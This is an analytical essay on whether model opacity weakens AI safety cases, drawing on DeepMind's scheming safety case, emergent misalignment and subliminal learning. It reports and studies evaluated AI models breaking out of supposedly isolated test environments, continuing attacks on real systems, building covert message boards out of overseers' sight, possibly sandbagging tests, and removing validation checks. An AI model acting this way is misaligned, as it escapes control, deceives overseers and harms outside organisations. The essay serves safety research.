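Confirmation bias may not explain this decision. OpenAI wanted to release the model and believed the evidence that supported releasing it, but an impartial person might also have preferred measurements to a vague feeling, and that would usually be sensible. We also know about this decision only because it went badly. Testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and if most of those models turn out fine, OpenAI's choice was less foolish than it now appears.

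A better criticism is that the favourable results had little bearing on the doubt. The offline evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. The A/B tests could mislead, because people may like a model for flattering them as well as for being useful, so a sycophantic model would be expected to do well. OpenAI acted as if users preferred the model because it was more useful.

Opacity probably contributed a little. If a pilot reports that an aircraft feels slightly off, mechanics can inspect the controls and perhaps find a worn bearing. OpenAI's staff couldn't inspect the weights and find the cause of the flattery, so the testers' complaint remained an impression. But sycophancy appears in ordinary conversations, so they could probably have exposed it without understanding the weights, by asking the model to comment on some bad business plans.

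OpenAI also knew something about how training had shaped the model. It had trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. Anyone who knows that training rewards approval has a reason to check for flattery, so OpenAI had the kind of partial design knowledge that helps people choose tests, and had it before the release. The missing evaluation and the decision to trust the existing ones did more harm than opacity. The episode would be better evidence for the claim if people couldn't have seen the fault by reading conversations.

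### Could design knowledge be worse?

In some ways, behavioural evidence is a better check on bias than a design. Hostile outsiders with access to the model can repeat a behavioural test without the developer's drawings, explanations or goodwill. A critic of an aircraft manufacturer may wait years for a wiring diagram, but millions of people could try the new GPT-4o on the day it appeared. They could publish what it wrote without having to win an argument with OpenAI about how it worked, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

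A tester can also decide in advance what will count as a failure. If the criterion is that the model must not lie in any of 1,000 conversations, a single lie breaches it, and a developer who wants to discount that lie has to explain why publicly. Design arguments often leave more to judgement. For example, an engineer's loyalty to a design might affect whether they judge two valves to be sufficiently independent.

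Knowing a design can also make people overconfident. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then asked them to write out step by step how some of the devices worked, and to rate themselves again. The ratings fell, because many people found they couldn't give the explanation they had thought they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for the plots of films. It was stronger for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones, apparently because people mistook seeing the parts for knowing how they worked.

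An assessor with a diagram of an aircraft may be in the same position. The Nimrod safety case could have established when the cross-feed duct was in use, but someone who thinks he knows what a duct is for has no reason to check. By comparison, an assessor who knows that nobody can explain a neural network may be more suspicious of every conclusion about it.

This is a serious objection, but in the experiment the illusion shrank when people had to write the explanation down, as aircraft engineers must when they write a specification. Readers can then compare each step with the code. Most of Rozenblit and Keil's participants were students thinking about household objects. Engineers who write specifications for a living may be less prone to the illusion, or their familiarity with a system may make them more prone to it.

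Nobody can apply the same remedy to a neural network. A developer who is too sure that a model is honest, if asked to explain step by step how it produces truthful answers, will have no answer or will guess. That ought to make the developer less confident. But the confidence probably came from good test results and months of pleasant use, not from a supposed understanding of the mechanism, so being unable to explain the mechanism doesn't reduce it. People can also describe a model as if it had a character, calling it helpful or careful, and feel that they have explained its behaviour. An experiment would be needed to show whether this produces an illusion as strong as the one about zips.

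The stronger of the two objections is that outsiders can repeat the developer's tests. This works well for problems that, like the flattery in GPT-4o, appear quickly, in public versions of a model, and under conditions that outsiders can recreate. But if a model misbehaves only after ten hours of work inside its developer's own network, everyone may have to rely on the developer's choice of tests and reading of the results. Confirmation bias is therefore likely to survive longest when only the developer can examine the model's behavior.

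Developers can limit the effect of confirmation bias without understanding their models any better. Before they see any results, they can write down their tests, criteria for failure and rule for stopping, and they can report every version of a test that they discard. Barrett and colleagues recommend that critics from inside and outside the company review the safety case specifically to find flaws, and outside reviewers have done this for a safety case from Google DeepMind. Such critics can notice that a convenient explanation lacks support and demand a test that would distinguish it from the alternatives, although evaluation awareness is hard to rule out with such a test.

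## Does opacity let false assumptions go unexamined?

A critic can demand proof of a premise only after noticing that the safety case depends on it. Engineers have to write down what each part of a system needs from the others, which makes premises easier to notice. Suppose an autopilot's altitude hold uses readings from a sensor. The software's developers must state which units the readings should be in, how often they must arrive, how large an error the software can tolerate and what it does if the readings stop. The sensor's manufacturer describes what the sensor supplies. If the software needs ten readings a second and the sensor supplies five, anyone with both documents can find the mismatch before the aircraft flies.

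Written assumptions can be false, but an outsider can find them and check them against the facts. The Nimrod safety case wrongly stated that a fire suppression system protected the affected zone, and Boeing made explicit but mistaken assumptions about how 737 MAX pilots would react to a fault. Engineers also leave some assumptions unwritten because they seem too obvious to mention.

A conclusion drawn from a test score can depend on just as many assumptions, but nobody has to state them. Suppose evaluators give a model 100 chances to delete a file unnoticed, and their monitor catches it every time. They conclude that the model couldn't delete files unnoticed on the company's own network. This follows only if the model tried its best, staff don't later give it better tools or a longer memory, the company's monitors are as good as the one in the test, and the test machines worked as the evaluators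 believed. Engineers often discover that two parts of an autopilot don't fit together when they connect them, but the evaluators could get the same score even if their assumptions were false.

Of these assumptions, only the one about effort concerns the inside of the model. Opacity is not the reason a false assumption survived if an assessor with full access to the networks, logs, deployment plans and staff could have found it to be false without knowing how the weights produce the model's behaviour.

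### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. They argued that even if the model was misaligned, it lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own. They didn't try to show that it was aligned.

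The argument rests on two claims. The first is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, so that it could evade oversight, and at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, the conclusion follows.

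For the first branch, Phuong and colleagues cited expert opinion on situational awareness and relied on a comparison with human employees for stealth. They argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second branch, they used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model must do something subversive and then remove the traces. In most of the awareness tests, the model can finish its task only if it realises that it has to change a configuration file.

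The second branch fails only if the model has both abilities, which seems to give it a margin of safety. But a model that deliberately did badly could invalidate both sets of tests at once, just as debris in one inlet pipe could disable two relief valves. The margin also gives little protection if the first branch is false and severe harm doesn't require both abilities, which no test of those abilities can rule out.

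### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes an independent attempt to find faults in this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends. They praised the safety case for being unusually explicit, and they could review it only because Google DeepMind had published it. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from the company.

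The reviewers had no system model, a description of what the safety case covers and how its parts interact. They couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant Gemini alone or Gemini together with its tools, memory and monitors. So they drew up their own system model with eleven components, including the software that assembles the prompts and the people who can intervene. In their view, the evaluations tested only one component, the language model itself.

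Their diagram exposed the assumption, easy to miss in a list of scores, that any stealth or situational awareness must come from Gemini. A prompt can include where a model is running, and a memory file can collect facts over many sessions. The surrounding software may let the model carry out a harmful plan as a series of steps that each look harmless. Gemini might therefore fail a test of awareness and still have all the information it needs when staff use it. Google DeepMind could have found this problem by drawing the same kind of diagram, without understanding any of the weights.

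The safety case was also vague about its setting, "internal deployment". The reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail. The case didn't define severe harm either, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

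### Does severe harm require great stealth?

The reviewers looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without much stealth, and described two in detail. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither case required anyone to hide anything, since the people responsible had access to important systems and the usual checks failed.

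Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The loss CrowdStrike caused meets that threshold, which contradicts Google DeepMind's claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

The CrowdStrike example is still largely relevant, even though the update was an accident and Google DeepMind's safety case is about deliberate harm. If checks can fail to stop a disastrous change whose author believed it was harmless, they can also fail to stop one whose author knew better, since that author would have to conceal only the intention. The difference between accident and intent matters more in a long campaign, such as a gradual takeover of the company's systems, because a model would have to avoid suspicion again and again. A claim limited to such campaigns might be true, but it would cover much less than the original.

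The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. Models can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can review, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake. In Google DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. Barrett and colleagues also found that the sources cited for expert consensus supported a weaker claim. These sources treat situational awareness as relevant to safety and a matter of degree, but don't establish that severe harm requires at least a basic level of it. One of them discusses failures that need no situational awareness.

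None of these objections depends on how Gemini works internally. The CrowdStrike failure had been public for about ten months when Google DeepMind published its argument, so a sceptical security engineer could have raised it in an afternoon.

### The three counter-cases

The reviewers also developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. They didn't argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

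In one counter-case, the reviewers criticized the evaluations, partly for reasons unrelated to opacity. Nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on the configuration-file problem, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim. Anyone who read the test descriptions carefully could have reached similar conclusions.

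Other objections in the same counter-case do depend on opacity. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model might have underperformed on purpose but didn't rule it out. A model that understood its situation would have both the means and a motive to do badly on a test of that understanding. An assessor who takes the low score at face value is therefore already assuming much of what the score is meant to prove. The tests also record only what the model does, so if it leaves the configuration file alone, an assessor can't tell whether it didn't realise that a change would help or realised this and decided against it.

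The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

Another counter-case is that the safety case assumes staff will oversee the model at least as well as companies oversee employees, but doesn't specify who reviews its work, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut it down. The remaining counter-case is that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. For example, results for one version of a model may not apply to the next if nobody controls the updates. The same objection would apply to an aircraft manufacturer that was equally careless with its software updates.

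The number of objections proves little, because the reviewers were looking for faults and some objections overlap. Their list of 20 specific doubts about the argument is more informative, because they credit Google DeepMind with having already noted half of them. The company's researchers had written, for instance, that models might act too fast for human overseers and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight. Google DeepMind had examined those assumptions, left them unresolved and judged that the safety case would hold in the near future anyway. The reviewers object that it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why the risk was acceptable.

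They held the argument to the standard for deploying a model, which may be unfair because they couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used it for that purpose or published it as research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. If the safety case was only a research exercise, it didn't need a full description of the system. But Google DeepMind kept a capability level for stealth and situational awareness in the April 2026 version, so it still needs to defend its reasons for concentrating on those two abilities.

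The safety case may also be out of date. Phuong and colleagues expected it to hold for immediate successors of the tested models within four months. But developers want models that plan well and understand their surroundings, because these abilities are useful, and they could also undermine the safety case. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. This finding concerns the models' tendencies rather than their abilities, but it is a reason not to extend old conclusions to new models.

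### The evaluations that reached real systems

In an appendix published in April 2026, Barrett and colleagues described a scenario in which a safety researcher at Google runs an evaluation in a test environment that mistakenly has unrestricted internet access, and the model escapes and establishes itself elsewhere. They considered this moderately plausible, and thought that stealth and situational awareness would help the model but were not necessary. Three months later, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached other organisations' systems during evaluations that staff had believed were isolated.

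Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the simpler of these failures. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the machines were online. In six runs, models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

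A technician could have checked whether the machines were online by trying to open a website from one of them, without understanding the models. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet and monitoring the logs during the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also says that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept the models from using the internet at all.

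It was much harder to predict what a model would do when it faced a real target. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system it was attacking was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 realised that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. Nobody could have predicted these differences by inspecting the weights, and a test with an imitation target might have been misleading, because the model could have recognised the imitation.

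As long as everyone believed that the machines were offline, they also had little reason to ask the question. In the Nimrod safety case, too, each false premise gave people less reason to check the others. In this case, the evaluators even wrongly told the models in the instructions that the machines were offline.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how they began, since none would have happened if the machines had been offline. It explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued after it had identified its target as real.

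### OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its incident on 21 July and said its benchmarks ran in a "highly isolated environment". The models could use the network only to install software through an internal service. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it applies to its products so that it could measure the most the models could do. Several models exploited previously unknown flaws, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test.

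According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the environment. A diagram would not have shown a flaw that nobody had discovered, but it would have shown that the models could reach a service that was itself online. An engineer could then have asked what would happen if that service failed to contain the models. Aviation regulators require the same kind of question by forbidding designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

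From late May, OpenAI also had evidence that contradicted the assumption of isolation. An internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, and had seen forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the internal service to fail. The leaders who responded didn't know that the message board existed or realise how significant the agents' communication was. Their team fixed some security problems and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again. A chemical plant could fail in the same way if the night shift saw a leak and the day shift never heard about it.

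OpenAI also had AI monitors that read models' reasoning, but didn't run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve them. Either way, OpenAI's decision not to monitor the evaluations rested on a judgement about where the danger lay, and an outsider could have questioned that judgement.

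According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. The account of the signs staff saw in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

Opacity plays a larger role in another assumption. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately, and gave many of them no means of communicating. Ordinary programs exchange messages only through channels someone built into them, so an engineer can list the channels and check the code for others. These agents made their own channel by leaving notes on a shared service, where other agents found them. Nobody could have learned of this behaviour from a specification. OpenAI believes it began in training on tasks where agents were supposed to cooperate, then spread to tasks where they were not.

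There was still some behavioural evidence. When OpenAI later searched the records of a training run, it found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common as the run went on. Someone could have found this earlier, but only if they had suspected that agents without communication tools might communicate.

The agents were also more persistent than the evaluation allowed for. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An assessor could have seen from the earlier results that some tasks might be impossible and asked what a determined model would do with them, but answering that question would have required watching models try.

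### Sorting the assumptions

The table sorts the main assumptions by whether the imagined assessor, who knows everything except how the weights work, could have challenged them. The companies didn't state every assumption in these words.

| Case | Assumption | How an assessor could have checked it | Did opacity protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Severe harm requires top human-level stealth. | By looking at past accidents | No |
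| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stealth and awareness can come only from the model itself. | By drawing the software around the model | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model did its best in the tests. | Only indirectly, through more behavioural evidence | Yes |
| Anthropic | The test machines were offline. | By trying to reach the internet from them | No |
| OpenAI | The test environment would contain the models. | By asking what would happen if one barrier failed, and by following up the signs seen in May | Mostly not |
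| OpenAI | Agents without communication tools would work separately. | By searching training records for messages | Partly |

Most of these assumptions could have been wrong in a conventional system too, and ordinary engineering could have exposed them. For example, Google DeepMind didn't need to understand Gemini's weights to say which parts of Google would use it. This supports the view of Feakins and colleagues that developers of frontier models have borrowed the term "safety case" without the engineering practice behind it.

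Opacity does make some ordinary mistakes more dangerous. If engineers could show from a model's design that it would never attack a real company, it would matter less whether a test machine was online. Nobody can show this, so most of the protection has to come from isolating the machine from the internet. If engineers wrongly assume it is isolated, they can lose nearly all of that protection, as happened in Anthropic's evaluations.

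The table probably also understates how often opacity hides a false assumption, because some false assumptions are much easier to discover than others. When a supposedly isolated machine goes online, it leaves records, and somebody may eventually complain. Nobody has shown whether Gemini 2.5 Pro deliberately did badly in its tests, and if it did, there may be no such trace.

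## Are hazards harder to recognise in a learned system?

A critic can find a false assumption by studying the argument that depends on it, but a hazard that nobody has listed doesn't appear in the argument. Engineers therefore use hazard analysis methods that make them look for hazards even where they don't expect any. Many of these methods start from a drawing or parts list that shows what each part is for, and nobody has one for the inside of a frontier model.

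### Two guide words and a coolant line

Engineers in chemical plants often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a drawing of the plant one pipe at a time and states what should happen in each pipe. It then combines that intention with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to produce possible deviations. For each deviation, the team records its possible causes and consequences, how the operators would notice it and what would protect them.

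Suppose a pump sends cold water from a tank through a pipe to cool a vessel of hot chemicals. The intention is a steady flow. The guide word "no" changes this to no flow, which could happen if the pump stopped or the tank were empty, and the vessel would then overheat. The drawing shows a spare pump, which would help if the first one broke down but not if the tank were empty, because both pumps draw from the same tank. The team therefore asks for an alarm on the water level.

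The guide word "reverse" gives a flow from the vessel to the tank. The pump normally pushes the other way, but if it stops while the vessel is under pressure, hot chemicals can run back along the pipe into a tank that wasn't designed to hold them. The remedy is a one-way valve. Someone who thought only about ways for the cooling to fail might have missed this danger. The team noticed it because they applied "reverse" to every pipe and knew what was at both ends of this one.

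Suppose an analyst tries the same method on the fortieth layer of a language model. The layer receives a list of numbers and should produce another list, but nobody specified what the second list should represent. The analyst can apply "no" by setting the layer's output to zero and reading what the model writes. The writing may get worse, perhaps on some subjects more than others, but he learns this only for the prompts he tries. He can apply "reverse" by changing the sign of every number, but he doesn't know what the layer's job is, so he can't say what the opposite of that job would be.

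The analyst can instead treat the whole model as one part, which should follow the user's instructions. "No" then gives a model that ignores an instruction, and "reverse" gives one that does the opposite, such as making a file public when the user asked to restrict it. He should list both hazards, but he can't say much about their causes. In the chemical plant, considering how a tank might be empty led the team to discover that the spare pump might be useless. Naming "something in the weights" as the cause doesn't lead to any such discovery, so the analyst can only propose protection outside the model, such as a program that checks file permissions. He also has one part to examine instead of hundreds of pipes, so his list depends heavily on which instructions he happens to imagine.

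*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty more generally. Engineers can use fault trees or failure modes analysis to search systematically for hazards in a system they designed to a precise specification, but developers of frontier models discover what a model can do only after training it.

### Analysing the controls around the model

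Some methods of hazard analysis don't require seeing inside every part of a system. Leveson and her colleague John Thomas described one of them, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in a 2018 handbook. Analysts using STPA study how people, software and machines control one another, because a system can be dangerous even when each part works as designed.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an imaginary AI company that uses a capable but untrusted AI agent for research. The agent can edit the company's code and browse the web, and the company fears that it will send secret code to outsiders. Mylius first named the loss (stolen intellectual property) and a hazard that could lead to it (the agent transmits sensitive data). He then drew a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of the system, including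 the safety team, the AI monitors, a human auditor and the software that passes work between them.

In the third stage, he asked how each command could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it would do harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for the wrong length of time. In the fourth stage, he asked why each of these might happen. The safety team might delay shutting down the agent because managers want the research finished. A bug might leave part of the agent's memory intact after a command to erase it. The agent might persuade the auditor to approve suspicious work, especially if the same person always audits it. It might also make small changes to files it is allowed to edit, leaving itself notes that survive the erasure.

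The last scenario resembles what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another on a shared software service. Mylius had imagined one agent writing to itself, but his starting list of hazards also included unauthorised communication channels. So an analyst could suspect this behaviour without understanding the network's weights. But foreseeing a hazard is easier than judging how likely it is, and a long list of scenarios can make the important ones hard to spot.

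Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He doesn't claim that only STPA could do this, and he had no other team's analysis of the same company to compare with his own. The safety case sketch he started from was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it proves little. He also took his hazards from an existing threat model that listed 18, so his analysis mostly found new ways for known hazards to arise.

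The analysis also explains little about the agent itself. Mylius attributes the notes in the files to weak monitoring, loose file permissions and the designers' mistaken belief that the agent would use files only for its work. These are good reasons to change the company's controls, but they don't explain why the agent would leave notes. If the agent were an ordinary program, an analyst could read the rule it follows and work out when it would give a dangerous command. Instead, the analyst has to assume the agent might do anything its permissions allow.

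Developers could use such methods much more than they had when Mylius wrote. Their safety policies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way to identify hazards. Opacity doesn't explain this omission, and the work involved is a poor excuse for it. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and Google estimated that discovering them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

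### Training on bad code

Researchers have discovered some hazards of neural networks only by experiment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. One would expect such training to make the model write insecure code, and perhaps to make it worse at programming, but not to affect its answers on other subjects.

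*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the experiment on four model families, with 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. It includes versions fine-tuned on secure code by the same procedure, to separate the effect of the security flaws from that of fine-tuning on code in general. Alignment fell in all four families after training on insecure code.

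Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the effect with data other than code, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had no safety training. They also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model's alignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that the misalignment is broad but affects some questions more than others. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning gave some indication of which answers would be misaligned afterwards.

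So researchers may now be able to predict part of the effect, but only because somebody first discovered it by accident. A HAZOP team could have applied the guide word "more" to fine-tuning and asked whether it might change more than the developer intended. But they could not have worked out that training on bad code would bring out bad intentions without knowing how the model represents the two.

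Even after the discovery, researchers disagree about what fine-tuning does to the model. It may undo the model's earlier alignment training, so that the model drifts back towards how it was before, or it may strengthen one particular tendency. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* argues that nobody can tell which explanation is right by observing the model's behaviour, although the two differ in what happens inside it. The distinction could matter for safety, because a developer who believes the first explanation will protect the alignment training, and one who believes the second will look for the tendency. By contrast, once the chemical plant's engineers know that chemicals ran back into the tank, they can trace the route on the drawing.

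### Learning to love wolves from numbers

In the same year, Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pass a preference to another through data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. After fine-tuning, the student is more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

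A preference for cats is harmless, but a developer might also train a new model on text from an older one and rely on a filter to remove anything objectionable. In this experiment, the filter worked as the researchers designed it to, and the preference still got through. The mistake was to assume that data couldn't carry a trait it never mentioned.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class, but for only four animals in an open Qwen model. Nief and colleagues got it to work with more animals, and also found that it was fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original table of weights *W*<sub>0</sub> unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

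*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *α* sets the size of the adjustment and *r*, the rank, sets how complicated it can be. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect faded at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

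The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a wolf after fine-tuning at rank 32. Before fine-tuning, it was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
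| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student trained with ChatGPT's prompt mentioned wolves very often when given that prompt again, but hardly ever when given Qwen's. Both prompts state only the model's name and maker and that it is a helpful assistant. A tester who used only Qwen's prompt would have concluded that the training had not produced this behaviour.

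Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. If so, it is a smaller hazard than it first seemed, at least for developers who train all the weights. But they tested small open models, and they note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* says that this service adjusts all the weights. If that was also true when Cloud and colleagues used it, LoRA can't explain their results with GPT-4o.

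Two surprising experiments don't prove that neural networks have more unrecognised hazards than designed systems, which also surprise their engineers. The experiments do show that an analyst who knows how a network is trained, but not what the training does, can't recognise some hazards.

### Hazards of general-purpose use

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what other companies will build with it. This, rather than opacity, could explain many of the hazards missing from safety cases for frontier models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk management begins by stating a system's intended use, operating conditions and boundaries. Developers can do this for a system built for a narrow purpose, which is the kind of system most AI standards assume.

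The makers of a spreadsheet program can read all of its code, but they can't list all its hazards because they don't know whether a customer will use it to plan a wedding or calculate drug doses. Engineers can list most of the hazards of a neural network that sorts parcels without understanding its weights, because they know what it can do to its surroundings, such as send a parcel to the wrong place or jam the conveyor belt. They may not know which parcels it will mishandle.

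So explaining a frontier model's weights would not complete its list of hazards, and customers can't easily complete it either. A hospital that uses the model for triage knows how it uses the model but not much about the model itself, and as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier may change the model in ways the customer can't control. Developers could reduce this problem by licensing a model only for stated uses, but the model would lose much of its value.

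General-purpose use explains the two experiments much less well. Betley and colleagues knew exactly what they were training the model to do and which questions they would ask it, but they were surprised by how it generalised. In practice the two problems also make each other worse. Because many customers can fine-tune a general-purpose model, the developer needs to predict the side effects of training sets it has never seen, and nobody can yet do this from the weights.

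### Where does the system end?

Before analysts can list a system's hazards, they have to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers who draw this boundary too tightly leave out things they are responsible for, so nobody addresses those risks, while engineers who draw it too widely have to answer for risks they can't control. Long, a doctoral student among the safety assurance researchers at York, thinks that anyone who applies safety assurance methods to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into the unsolved scientific problems of agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason.

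An autopilot stays inside the boundary its designers draw because it can't install software or recruit other systems, but a capable agent may be able to do both. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) asks what "the agent" was when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. It might have been the weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group that pooled its discoveries through the message board. Autio is a product manager writing on a personal blog, but he makes the good practical point that each answer suggests a different thing to fix. Someone who examined one copy at a time would have missed a strategy that persisted from one copy to the next.

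*embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* takes a theoretical approach. Classical accounts of rational choice treat an agent as separate from its environment, but a real agent is part of the environment it reasons about and can change the machines it runs on or the people who supervise it.

These difficulties come from what the agent can do more than from opacity. If engineers understood every weight of an agent that could write programs and send messages, they would still have to decide whether a program it wrote was part of the system, but they could work out when it would write one. Without that knowledge, they can draw the system boundary around everything the agent can reach and try to keep that area small. A review of Google DeepMind's safety case includes a model with eleven components for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the task isn't hopeless for a particular deployment, though it has to be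 repeated whenever the agent gets a new tool.

### Searching for hazards at scale

Developers might not need to deduce hazards from a design if they can search for them on a large enough scale. OpenAI gives its auditing agents considerable computing power to do this. An agent sets the model a task, watches what it does, then changes the task or the environment and tries again. Besides the borrowed credentials and fabricated records, these audits have found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress and trying to break out of an isolated environment to recover lost data. When a finding reveals a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company confirms the finding and builds a new test.

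All of these examples are new instances of known kinds of hazard. OpenAI already tests whether its models circumvent restrictions, exceed their permissions and mislead users, and each example fits at least one of these categories. We shouldn't conclude much from a handful of published examples, particularly as the categories are so broad that almost any misconduct would fit one. But nothing OpenAI has published from its audits is as unexpected as emergent misalignment.

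Like the auditing agents, engineers doing a HAZOP look for kinds of hazard they already know about, such as cooling failure and reverse flow. But because they check each pipe on the plant drawing, they have a reason to think they haven't overlooked these hazards anywhere in the plant. An auditing agent may try a million tasks, but it has no equivalent drawing that shows which ones it left out. The audits' main weakness is therefore that nobody can tell how much they have covered, and their failure to find new kinds of hazard matters less.

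Emergent misalignment shows both the power and the limits of a search. If 20% of a model's answers are misaligned, an auditor who asks ten questions has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of seeing at least one, assuming the answers are independent. Such an audit would easily have exposed the fine-tuned model. But an audit of GPT-4o before anyone fine-tuned it on insecure code could not have found the problem, because the model didn't have it yet. To find the hazard, an auditor had to think of varying the training data as well as the questions. Subliminal learning would have been harder still to find, because the auditor would also have had to use the right system prompt.

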